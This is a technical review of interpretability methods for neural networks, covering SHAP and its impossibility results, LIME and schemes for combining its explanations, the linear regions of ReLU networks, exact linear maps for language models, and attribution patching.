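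Bordt and von Luxburg extend Shapley values with separate scores for groups of up to n features. These scores recover models with interactions of up to n features, but estimating them can take a lot of data. On an artificial checkerboard function, Bordt and von Luxburg estimated a three-way interaction precisely. Using up to a million samples, they could detect a seven-way interaction but not measure it well.

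The number of attribution scores needed to support a global claim about an additive model depends on how irregular its one-feature functions can be. Günther and colleagues prove that if these functions are decision trees of unlimited depth, no finite number of SHAP explanations is informative, because such a tree can change its output on an arbitrarily small interval around each explained input. SHAP is informative for decision trees of bounded depth. Günther and colleagues count explanations as informative only if a user can rule out functions with certainty, and they leave open whether many explanations could make some functions improbable.

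### Why zero scores on all the data are not enough

Scientists often average a feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the feature if the average is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example where this fails, using data that lie on a ring in two dimensions. The first feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring, even though the function depends on that feature. This can happen because SHAP combines feature values from different inputs, so it also evaluates the function at points off the ring, and the function's values there can cancel the feature's effect on the ring.

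A feature is provably irrelevant to a model if its SHAP value is zero at every combination of values that the features take separately, including combinations that never occur together. If the feature's average SHAP value over these combinations is small but not zero, the effect of removing it is bounded. In practice, applying these results requires shuffling each column of the data independently before computing and averaging the scores. The scores then support a global claim, but only because they cover a wider range of inputs than the original data.

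### When the global question is easier to compute

An explanation that supports a claim may still take too much computation to find. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) study sufficient reasons in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. A sufficient reason is a set of features that fixes the prediction whatever values the other features take. A local sufficient reason does this for one input and a global one for every input. Sufficient reasons are not additive scores, but they allow an exact comparison of local and global questions.

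| Model | Finding the smallest local sufficient reason | Finding the smallest global sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| ReLU network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm, and computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are even harder. For a linear classifier, one can answer the local question by ranking the features by how much they contribute to one prediction and keeping the largest. The global question is harder because the ranking changes with the input. For trees and neural networks, the local question is harder than the global one.

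When three people decide by majority vote and all vote yes, any two of the votes settle the result, so there are three minimal local sufficient reasons. The only global one contains all three votes, because each vote decides the result in some election. Bassan and colleagues prove that the minimal global sufficient reason is always unique, while the number of minimal local ones can grow exponentially with the number of features. But the global reason may not be very useful, because it includes every feature that ever affects the output, which for a real model may be nearly all of them.

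In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) relax the requirement so that the fixed features need to preserve the prediction only with a chosen probability. The global version averages this probability over inputs. The minimal global set is then no longer unique. But if the probabilities are taken over a fixed dataset, a polynomial-time algorithm can still find a set from which no feature can be dropped, for any model that itself runs in polynomial time. The local version of this problem remains NP-hard for neural networks.

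The difference arises because fixing another feature never lowers the global average, but can lower the probability for one input. Suppose a model outputs 1 unless x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and all four inputs are equally likely. At (1,1) the output is 1, which a random input matches with probability ¾. Fixing x₁ = 1 lowers this to ½, but the average over all four inputs rises from 0.625 to 0.75 when x₁ is fixed. Because the average never falls, an algorithm can start with all the features and drop them one at a time. Once no single feature can be removed, no smaller subset of those left will work either. The result applies to the chosen dataset and may not extend to new inputs.

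### Replies, and what remains open for trained models

The impossibility theorem limits what anyone can infer from the scores of attribution methods that satisfy both of its axioms. SHAP and integrated gradients are two such methods, so Sarpong and Commey misread the theorem when they describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that it is unsurprising for a linear attribution to fail on a highly nonlinear model. It proves a different negative result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and a positive one for attributions that score groups of features together. Grouping is a sensible response to interactions. But the original theorem is stronger than the objection suggests, because its counterexamples can be as simple as |t|, which has one feature and two linear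 pieces.

A better defence of SHAP is that it was never meant to describe how a model behaves near an input. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that Shapley values do not depend on that neighbourhood and are unrelated to the gradient. But people use the scores to predict the effects of changing inputs. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

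The theorems also allow the model to be any member of a rich class, while a researcher has one trained model. Training may favour functions whose gradients change slowly, and Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that simple learned functions explain why gradients did better on tabular data. Their networks were small, though, and none processed text. Günther and colleagues also limit their results to tabular data and leave language models to future work.

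The same reasoning could apply inside a language model if we treat an activation as the input and the later layers as f, but we would need experiments to tell whether those layers behave like the counterexamples.

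## Tests of fitted local models combined into a global explanation

The impossibility theorem generally doesn't apply to LIME's weights, so we have to rely mainly on experiments to learn whether LIME's local models combine into a reliable global explanation. These experiments treat the network as a single function from inputs to outputs, so there are no layer-by-layer maps whose errors could compound. They mostly test whether explanations of individual inputs can be combined across inputs.

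### How LIME fits a local model

LIME marks each word of a text, or each patch of an image, as present (1) or absent (0). To alter a text, it draws at random the number of words to keep and then the words themselves, so about half of the altered versions lack more than half of the words. It then finds the weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) (f(z) − w·z′)²

Here f(z) is the complex model's output on the altered version z, and z′ is the list of ones and zeros for z. π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is the weight of a version at distance D from the original, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly this weight falls with distance. To limit the explanation to K words, Ribeiro and colleagues first select the words with the lasso, a regression that penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. They then refit the weights of the selected words.

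"Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME on simple sentiment classifiers that used at most ten features for any review. LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of those features on average. But LIME can only explain a prediction by the presence or absence of features, such as patches of an image, so it can't explain why a model labels every sepia-toned photo "retro".

### The neighbourhood is a choice

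For text, LIME uses cosine distance. If no word repeats, a version that keeps a quarter of the words is at distance 0.5 from the full text. That version gets about 2% of the full text's weight with σ = 0.25 and 78% with σ = 1.

Changing the width of the sampling range can reverse the sign of a feature's weight. Suppose f(a) = a³ − a and we want to explain the output at a = 0. If we sample evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the best-fitting line has a slope of −0.85. Between −2 and 2, the slope is 1.4. Each line is the best linear summary of its own range, and the model doesn't determine which range a person should care about. The metric a classifier uses to compare data also matters. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) warns that explanations under different metrics may not be interchangeable, even when performance is similar.

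A close fit doesn't show that a local explanation is reliable. Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2018), in *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*, added noise to the features LIME used to explain image and text classifiers, but left the classifiers' own inputs unchanged. LIME still reproduced the classifiers' decisions almost perfectly from very noisy features. They conclude that such explanations can overfit the decision boundary and mislead people.

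### Choosing and clustering explanations

Submodular pick, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced with LIME, chooses a few explanations for a person to read. It defines a feature's importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute weights over all explained inputs. The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them. Submodular pick repeatedly adds the explanation that raises coverage the most.

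Ribeiro and colleagues tested submodular pick with two versions of their newsgroup classifier. The original scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the same two topics. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Choosing by held-out accuracy would therefore select the worse classifier. People who read explanations of six posts were good at picking the better one, especially when submodular pick had chosen the posts.

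This result is useful, but choosing between two classifiers is easier than predicting how one of them will behave. Submodular pick also selects explanations to cover features rather than inputs, and it ignores the signs of the weights. In the earlier s·x example, x has weight +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. Once one explanation in the set includes x, adding another in which x has the opposite sign doesn't increase coverage, so the reader may never learn that the effect reverses.

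In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) cluster explanations instead. They take the absolute value of each feature's attribution, divide it by the total, and group explanations that rank the features similarly. They then report one representative explanation for each cluster and the number of inputs in it. In one artificial dataset, feature A alone determined the class for 75% of inputs and feature B for the rest. The method found clusters with 72% and 28% of the test inputs.

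This was an easy test because the two groups occupied separate regions of the input space. Taking absolute values again hides sign reversals. The representative explanations rank features but don't predict outputs, so one can't measure how closely they reproduce the network.

### ExplainReduce

Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, avoid this last problem by selecting local models for how well they predict. They take m local models and n inputs, and compute a loss matrix:

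Lᵢⱼ = loss of local model i on input j

The loss measures how far the local model's prediction is from the complex model's output. A local model covers an input if its loss on that input is at most a tolerance ε. The aim is to find a small set of k local models, called proxies, that together cover as many inputs as possible. Other options are to minimise the average loss when each input uses the proxy with the lowest loss on it, or to balance this average against coverage.

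There are about 255 billion ways to choose five local models out of 500, so ExplainReduce uses a greedy algorithm. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the local model that most improves the set. A local model never adds more coverage to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. A classic theorem therefore guarantees that the k models chosen this way achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best coverage possible with any k of the available models.

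For the average loss, the guarantee applies only to the reduction from a starting value, so if the starting loss is 1 and the best set achieves 0.01, the greedy set could still have a loss of 0.37. Greedy sets did much better than this when Seppäläinen and colleagues compared them with optimal sets, using five proxies per set and four datasets with 100 LIME explanations per dataset. The greedy sets covered 78% to 86% of inputs on average, and the optimal ones 80% to 87%. When the greedy algorithm minimised loss, its training loss averaged 1.25 to 2.1 times the optimum, but its test loss was at most about 1.2 times the optimum.

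The main experiments used twelve datasets, including air quality measurements, census records, molecules and simulated particle collisions. The complex models were neural networks for four datasets and other types, such as random forests, for the rest. On most datasets, about five proxies predicted the complex model's outputs on new inputs at least as well as the full set of local models did, and adding more proxies helped little.

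ExplainReduce also matched or beat three other ways of combining explanations, except on the telescope data, where GLocalX, which merges local decision rules, did slightly better. ExplainReduce and submodular pick ran in seconds, while GLocalX and a method based on integer programming took hundreds or thousands of seconds.

These results support Pedreschi and colleagues' assumption that similar inputs have similar explanations, at least for tables with at most 57 columns. Five linear models might cover far less of a language model's behavior, because its inputs vary much more.

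### What the assignment rule costs

The global explanation consists of the proxies and a rule that assigns inputs to them. For the original data, ExplainReduce assigns each input to the proxy with the lowest loss, which requires knowing the complex model's output. Under this rule, five constant predictions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would come within 0.1 of every possible probability without explaining the model. High coverage on the original data is therefore weak evidence by itself.

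For a new input, Seppäläinen and colleagues find the nearest training input and use its proxy. The full explanation therefore includes the training inputs and a measure of distance, which makes it far less compact than five linear models. They acknowledge that their method ignores where in the input space each proxy applies, so one proxy might apply to scattered inputs that have no simple description.

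Two linear proxies, x and −x, can together reproduce f(x) = |x| exactly. If the training inputs nearest to zero are −1 and 0.5, a new input of −0.1 gets the proxy x because it is closer to 0.5. The proxy predicts −0.1 instead of 0.1, a small error because the two lines meet at zero. But its slope is 1 where the true slope is −1, so it implies that raising x slightly increases the output when it actually decreases it. In a test that compares only outputs, this mistake would barely affect the score.

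On the census data, a single global linear model had a lower test loss than even the full set of local models, although it covered only about 60% of inputs. The local models did better on the training data. They may have lost this advantage on the test data through poor assignment of new inputs to local models, overfitting or both.

Another option is to train the assignment rule along with the local models. Al-Shedivat and colleagues do this with contextual explanation networks, in which a neural network mixes linear models from a shared dictionary and predicts with the mixture. They trained one to classify groups of households in Uganda as poor or not, using satellite images and survey data. It mostly used one of two linear models, one for urban areas and the other for rural areas, and was right 81.5% of the time, compared with 77.4% for an ordinary network. People can understand a rule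 like "urban or rural", but the network that applies it to satellite images still needs to be explained.

### When similar inputs get different explanations

Assigning a new input to its neighbour's explanation is risky if explanations change quickly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this by searching near each input for the point that maximises

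(change in explanation) / (change in input)

LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier, but their explanations for a small neural network varied considerably between some neighbouring inputs. On handwritten digits, small perturbations affected the explanations from every method tested, and LIME's most of all. In another example, a barely visible change to a photo of a dog produced a very different saliency map, although the classifier's probability for the correct breed only went from 0.7308 to 0.7307. A follow-up to these tests, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), concludes that most methods at the time were not robust even when the model they explained was.

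But stability isn't always desirable. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that first checks whether a feature is above or below 3. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, and the model may use entirely different features for them. If it does, an accurate explanation should change abruptly between them.

Seppäläinen and colleagues note that many local models with different weights may fit the same input about equally well. This would explain why LIME's weights can be unstable even though a few proxies reproduce the outputs. It also favours grouping local models by their predictions, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues group them by their weights. Applying an input's local model to neighbouring inputs is a more informative test of stability. Seppäläinen and colleagues did this with each input's five nearest neighbours, and on gas turbine data small proxy sets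 had about the same loss as the full set.

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) used a few thousand steps of gradient descent to alter an image so that its explanation resembled a chosen target while the classifier's output stayed nearly constant. For example, they made the explanation map for a picture of a dog look like that of a cat. This worked for six explanation methods, including gradients and integrated gradients, and the changes to the image were hardly visible.

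For gradients, they trace the problem to curvature. Consider the surface of all inputs on which the model gives the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so it turns as one moves along a curved part. They prove that

change in the gradient's direction ≤ maximum curvature × distance along the surface

For f = x₁² + x₂², the output is constant on circles around the origin, and a circle of radius r has a curvature of 1/r. Moving 0.1 along a circle of radius 0.1 turns the gradient by 57 degrees without changing the output. The altered images came from a targeted search, so we can't use them to estimate how often ordinary inputs have this problem. The gradient is still correct at the altered image, but it describes the model only over a very short distance.

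Averaging gradients over a wider neighbourhood makes explanations more stable. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for SmoothGrad and C-LIME, with a bound on instability that doubles when the sampling width halves. Wider averaging also makes the explanations less local. For f(a) = |a|, averaging over a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a slope of −0.68 at a = −0.1 and 0.68 at a = 0.1. With a standard deviation of 1, the slopes are −0.08 and 0.08, which are closer together but further from the true slopes of −1 and 1.

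### Probabilistic linear explanations

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) specify the neighbourhood in which an explanation is claimed to hold and prove a bound on its error there. They represent an input x by d features, each +1 or −1, and sample nearby inputs z by flipping each feature independently with probability 1/(1 + e^σ), so a larger σ means a smaller neighbourhood. The explanation w may have at most k nonzero weights, and w·x must equal f(x), which LIME does not require.

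Suppose a model sets a loan's interest rate at 8%. The explanation might be that a low debt ratio lowered the rate by 3 percentage points and a short credit history raised it by 11.

They distinguish two errors, which they measure with squared differences:

- **Fidelity error** is how far w·z is from f(z), averaged over the neighbourhood.
- **Relevance error** is how far f(z) is from f(x), averaged only over inputs for which w·z = w·x.

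The second error is what matters to someone who wants to know whether applicants with the same weighted total get similar rates. Whenever w·z = w·x, the explanation predicts f(x) for z, so the two squared differences are equal. The probability of this is at least the probability that none of the k weighted features flips, which is 1/(1 + e^−σ)^k. Therefore

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^−σ)^k × fidelity error

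With k = 5, the factor rises from about 1.3 at σ = 3, where each feature flips 5% of the time, to 32 at σ = 0, where every combination of features is equally likely. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for explanations that cover the whole input space.

Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is intractable for neural networks in general, so Koriche and colleagues minimise fidelity error on samples instead. For k = 5 and 100 features, their theory requires about 2.9 million samples to estimate the fidelity error to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, though far fewer sufficed in practice. Their explanations had lower relevance error than LIME's, but LIME sometimes had lower fidelity error, which they attribute to its explanations not having to match f(x) at the input x. Each explanation still concerns one input, and combining several would again require a rule for assigning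 new inputs to explanations.

### Linear surfaces over a language model's stated reasons

In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025) fit local surrogates to language models' reports about their own decisions. They prompt a model to classify a text, state a probability, and list its reasons with importance weights. They condense the reasons to five factors, change the weights slightly, and prompt the model for a new probability given the same text and the new weights. After repeating this about 50 times, they fit a linear model that predicts the stated probability from the weights.

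To decide how far to change the weights, they estimate the curvature H with a quadratic fit and balance the error from curvature against the error from noise. With n samples, d factors and noise variance s², the best radius is

δ = (9ds² / (n‖H‖²))^(1/(4 + d))

With five factors, doubling the curvature shrinks this radius by only 14%. Discarding samples outside the radius improved the fit for all four language models in the study.

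Even so, the linear models explained only 16% to 42% of the variance in stated probabilities on average, depending on the language model and dataset. Chen and colleagues attribute the low values partly to texts on which the language model was confident, where changing the weights barely changed the probability. Their statistical test for nonlinearity did not reject linearity for 466 of 529 surrogates, but this is weak support because such a test can easily miss curvature in noisy data.

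In a stronger test, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite each text to reflect different factor weights, for example by making a film review sound more positive. They then asked for a new probability and new weights. The surrogates predicted the new probabilities better than a constant did, so the stated reasons and probabilities changed together to some extent when the text itself changed.

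LAMP measures whether a model's stated probabilities vary consistently with its stated reasons. It uses no internal activations, and Chen and colleagues say they do not test whether the reasons cause the decision. The prompt tells the model to base its probability on the weights it receives, so a good linear fit might partly reflect how well the model follows instructions. The factors also differ from text to text, so one can't simply average the coefficients into a global account of how the model classifies.

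## Exact linear maps computed for a single input

LIME and LAMP estimate a linear map from samples, so the map usually has some error even close to the input it describes. For many networks, a researcher can instead compute a map that reproduces the output at that input exactly. This map is also exact throughout a region around the input in a ReLU network, but in a language model it is generally exact only at the input itself.

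### Where a ReLU network is exactly linear

*What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) writes out a whole network by treating each ReLU unit as a multiplier of 1 or 0. With two hidden layers,

f(x) = W₃S₂(x)(W₂S₁(x)(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

The Ws are weight matrices and the bs are biases. Each S(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. While the same units stay active, the S matrices don't change, so f is affine (a linear map plus a constant). The inputs that share an activation pattern form a linear region. These regions are convex, so if two inputs share a pattern, every input on the line segment between them shares it too.

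Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example with two units. The inputs x and y are each 1 or −1, and the network should output 1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same:

f(x, y) = ReLU(x + y + 2) − 2 ReLU(x + y) − 1

(Their printed formula has a bias of 1 in the first unit, but the outputs they list require 2.)

| Region | Active units | Map |
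|---|---|---|
| x + y < −2 | Neither | −1 |
| −2 < x + y < 0 | First only | x + y + 1 |
| x + y > 0 | Both | −x − y + 1 |

No input activates only the second unit, since x + y would have to be above 0 and below −2.

At (1,1) the output is −1 and the gradient is (−1,−1). Within the same region, the gradient gives the exact change in output, which is the sum of the effects of changing x and y. But the linear map for this region gives 3 at (−1,−1), where the network outputs −1.

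Integrating the gradient along the path fixes this error, and in a ReLU network the integral is a finite sum. Half of the line from (1,1) to (−1,−1) lies in the region where both units are active, whose map predicts a change of 4 over the full line. The other half lies in the middle region, whose map predicts −4. Weighting each prediction by one half gives the correct total change of 0. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) describes an algorithm that finds every region larger than a chosen minimum size along a line, so one can do the same calculation in larger networks.

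### How many regions there are and how close their boundaries lie

A network with n ReLU units has at most 2ⁿ activation patterns. In some specially constructed networks, the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, but *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that adding a little noise to the weights of one such network removes most of its regions. The paper also proves that in randomly initialised networks, the average number of regions along a line grows only in proportion to the number of units.

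They also trained fully connected networks to classify images from MNIST, a standard dataset of small images of handwritten digits. Throughout training, the number of regions along a line stayed close to the number of units. In a flat slice through three of the images, a network with 192 units had roughly 40,000 regions, about the square of the number of units.

The distance from an input to the nearest boundary was typically between 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. For 192 units, that is between 0.002 and 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel from black to white moves the input a distance of 1, more than a hundred times as far. The nearest boundary may lie in a different direction, but a change this large could easily take the input out of the region.

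Later work found that regions near the data can grow if training continues long enough. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, estimated the density of regions around an input by counting the units that switch within a small neighbourhood. In a network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, this density fell after about 10,000 steps, or 2,000 passes through the images. The region boundaries moved away from the training images and gathered near the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Hanin and Rolnick trained for only 20 passes through the data, which may be why they didn't see this. After long training, a local map may therefore apply over a larger area around a typical training image than around an input near the decision boundary.

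In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) show theoretically that networks with lower-dimensional internal representations have a lower density of boundaries between linear regions near the data. They also show that this density limits how much the output varies over the data.

*Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) provides a way to check whether the linear map at a particular input also holds nearby. If C units might switch within a given radius of the input, that neighbourhood contains at most 2ᶜ linear regions. If C is 0, the local map is exact throughout the neighbourhood.

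Listing every region and its map would give an exact global description of the network, but Sattelberg and colleagues call this "wildly impractical" because there are so many regions. Even counting them is computationally hard in general, according to *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025).

Counting regions can also make a network seem more nonlinear than it is. When one unit switches, the network's matrix changes only by that unit's contribution, which may be tiny. Two inputs in different regions can therefore have nearly the same map.

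### Why transformers are harder

Attention makes it harder to divide a transformer's inputs into linear regions. With a single token, an attention head has only one position to attend to, so its attention weight is always 1 and the head is a fixed linear map. *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) starts from this case and treats a token's path through the layers as piecewise linear. With several tokens, attention between them can move a token's vector onto a different piecewise linear path.

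*Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) counts affine regions in idealised transformers that are piecewise linear. With L layers of H heads each, the largest possible number of regions grows as N^(HL), where N is the input length, if H is smaller than the residual stream's dimension. For 12 layers of 12 heads, the exponent is 144. This is a maximum over possible weights, and trained models may have far fewer regions, as Hanin and Rolnick found for simpler networks. Real transformers also use smooth functions that are not linear on any region.

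### Golden's equivalent linear maps

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, computes an exact linear map for one prompt at a time despite these smooth functions. The method writes each operation as A(x)·x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input, as S(x) does in a ReLU network. Golden then freezes every A(x) at its value on the prompt:

- Swish, a smooth alternative to ReLU, computes x·sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid is a number between 0 and 1. Golden freezes the sigmoid and keeps x as the variable. Llama 3 multiplies Swish(Wx) by a second linear function Zx, and there Golden freezes all of Swish(Wx).
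- Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size. Golden freezes the divisor.
- In attention heads, Golden freezes the attention pattern, as Ameisen and colleagues do in attribution graphs, and keeps the information that the heads move as the variable.

The software that computes gradients has a "detach" operation, which makes it treat a chosen quantity as a constant. Detaching the frozen factors doesn't change the model's output. It changes only the computed derivative, which Golden calls the detached Jacobian, J⁺. This has one matrix for each input token, and together the matrices reproduce the model's output vector y, from which the model computes its next-token scores:

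y = J₁⁺x₁ + J₂⁺x₂ + … + Jₖ⁺xₖ

Here xᵢ is the vector for token i. Each matrix depends on the whole prompt but multiplies only its own token's vector. The equation has no added constant because the method relies on linear layers without biases, which many open-weight models use.

On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the relative error was below 10⁻¹³ in double-precision arithmetic. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reported errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision. The error shrinks as precision increases, as expected if it comes only from rounding. The ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the output.

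Golden's main tests used Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Other tests covered Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a version of Qwen 3 trained on outputs from DeepSeek R1, and the earlier paper included a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Computing the full map for an eight-token prompt took about 10 seconds on Llama 3.2 3B. At that speed, a million such prompts would take one GPU about 116 days.

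### What the singular values show

Golden analyses each matrix with a singular value decomposition, which splits it into pairs of input and output directions. Each pair has a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix stretches the input direction. Golden looks for the tokens that best match each direction. For the bridge prompt, Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most", and the leading output directions match tokens such as "most" and "first". The input directions match "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and some tokens with no clear connection to the prompt.

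Golden estimates how many directions matter using the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For example, singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 102/100 = 1.02. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, so one direction dominated.

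On the bridge prompt, Golden also computed maps from the input to each layer, and their stable rank mostly fell with depth. For a single token, multiplying the frozen maps of successive layers gives exactly the map through all of them. For longer prompts, the calculation also needs terms for the information that moves between tokens.

Golden concludes that language models operate in "extremely low-dimensional subspaces". The stable rank measurements support this for individual prompts, though stable rank gives little weight to small singular values. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has a stable rank of only 2, even though the small ones might determine which of two likely tokens the model favors. Low rank on every prompt also doesn't imply low dimension across prompts. If a thousand prompts each have a map with a single output direction, and those directions are all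 perpendicular, the model uses a thousand dimensions.

A comparison of Qwen 3 and Llama 3 over the same 100 phrases has a similar problem. For 38 of them, Golden found related non-English tokens among Qwen 3's secondary directions, such as the Chinese words for "vase" and "window" after "The broken". Golden infers that Qwen 3 uses a unified representation across languages. The count shows that such tokens often appear, but establishing a unified representation would require testing whether the same directions recur across different phrases and affect the model's behaviour on them.

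### Exact at one point, but not the derivative

Consider f(x) = x², written as x times x. At x = 3, freezing the first x gives the linear map 3x, which reproduces the output of 9 exactly. If x rises to 3.1, the true change is 0.61. The derivative at 3 is 6 and predicts 0.6, but the frozen map predicts only 0.3. At x = 5 the frozen map gives 15 instead of 25. The product rule explains the difference for any function of one number written this way:

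f′(x) = A(x) + A′(x)x

The frozen map includes A(x) but omits A′(x)x, the term that accounts for how the multiplier A changes with x. Within a linear region of a ReLU network, A is constant, so A′ is zero and the frozen map is the true derivative.

| Map | Reproduces the output at x | Predicts the effect of small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Affine map of a ReLU region | Yes | Yes, exactly within the region |
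| Ordinary Jacobian of a transformer | Not in general | Yes, approximately |
| Detached Jacobian of a transformer | Yes | Not in general |

The detached Jacobian can be wrong about the effect of even simple changes to the input. Doubling a vector doesn't change its normalised version, because the divisor doubles too. The detached Jacobian keeps the divisor fixed, so it predicts that the output will double.

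Reproducing the output exactly at one input also doesn't determine the linear map. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² sends x to y exactly, regardless of how the network computes y. The choice of what to freeze selects one of many such maps. For example, f = x₁x₂ outputs 6 at (3,2). Freezing x₁ gives the map 3x₂, which credits the whole output to x₂, while freezing x₂ gives 2x₁, which credits it all to x₁. Golden makes a similar choice for attention, crediting the information a head moves but not whatever made the head attend to that position.

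Golden recognises that the map is accurate only at its own input and calls it "pointwise" linear. He argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are separate tokens, so there is little need to explore the space between token vectors. This reasonably addresses the concern about tiny changes, but replacing one word with another is a large change, and the detached Jacobian doesn't generally predict its effect. Applied to the new prompt, the Jacobian gives the output the model would have if every gate, divisor and attention pattern stayed as it was on the original prompt.

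### Testing whether a map transfers

To test transfer, a researcher could compute A at one prompt x, apply it to other prompts x′ from a stated range, and compare A(x)x′ with the model's output f(x′). The map should predict f(x′) better than a constant does, and ideally as well as a single linear map fitted to the whole range. If the claim concerns the effect of a word, the researcher should also replace that word and compare the predicted and actual changes in output.

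In a pilot experiment, Golden reused a map in this way, but to steer the model rather than predict its output. Golden computed a detached Jacobian up to an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the token vectors of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden presents one example from each of three models and takes their success as evidence that the map captures real semantic content.

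The result is evidence that the map does not transfer between prompts. A map that held for both prompts would have reproduced the second prompt's normal activations, but this one carried over content from the first. Its low stable rank may explain why. A matrix with one dominant output direction sends almost every input along that direction, so a map whose leading output is "Bridge" will tend to produce "Bridge" from any prompt.

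Sattelberg and colleagues came closer to testing whether local maps can combine over inputs. They grouped the local maps of four networks trained on MNIST and replaced each map with its group's centre. With ten centres, or even just one, the networks kept much of their accuracy, except for a ResNet, a deeper type of network. A single centre applies the same linear map to every image, so this is some evidence that local maps can combine. But MNIST is an easy case, since an ordinary linear classifier gets about nine in ten of its digits right. The test also measured only accuracy, so a simplified network could score well even if changing an image affected its output differently from the original network's.

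The result may also depend on the type of network. *TropEx* (Trimmel, Petzka and Sminchisescu, 2021) extracted the linear maps of convolutional and fully connected networks and found significant differences in how the two types use their linear regions to generalise to new data.

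## Gradient estimates checked against measured interventions

A researcher can test a local linear account of a language model by changing one internal component and measuring the effect on the output. Activation patching measures this effect, and attribution patching estimates it linearly from gradients. Because each comparison changes one component on one pair of prompts, it mainly tests whether the effect stays proportional to the size of the change.

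### How attribution patching works

In a common test, the clean prompt mentions John and Mary and then has John give a bag to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the bag, and the answer is "John". The metric is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Attribution patching then takes three passes through the model:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store every activation.
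2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric on the corrupted prompt, which gives the gradient with respect to every activation.

For each component, the researcher subtracts the corrupted activation from the clean one, multiplies each entry of the difference by its gradient and sums the results. If two entries of a head's output differ by 0.3 and −0.2, and their gradients are 2 and 1, the estimated effect is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Activation patching needs a separate run for each effect, so measuring every neuron activation in the language model Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt would take 2.7 billion runs.

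The estimates for the heads in a layer add up to the estimate for the whole layer because they all come from one gradient. This doesn't show that the measured effects also add up.

Nanda introduced attribution patching in 2023 as a way to generate hypotheses. Researchers had already used similar formulas to decide which parts of a network to prune. Nanda suggests using activation patching to check the components with the largest estimates. This makes false negatives worse than false positives, because activation patching can show that a component with a high estimate is unimportant, but nobody checks an important component with a low estimate.

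### Early failures and repairs

Attribution patching worked badly on the residual stream near the last layer, where Nanda had expected it to be almost perfect because little computation remains. The cause was normalisation. Suppose a patch changes the stream from (1,0) to (0,1). Both vectors have length 1, so normalising leaves them unchanged and the correct result is (0,1). But stretching a vector doesn't change its normalised version, so the gradient at (1,0) is zero along the vector's current direction. The linear estimate therefore misses the fall in the first coordinate and gives (1,1). Patching a single head's output changes the stream much less, so normalisation distorts that estimate less.

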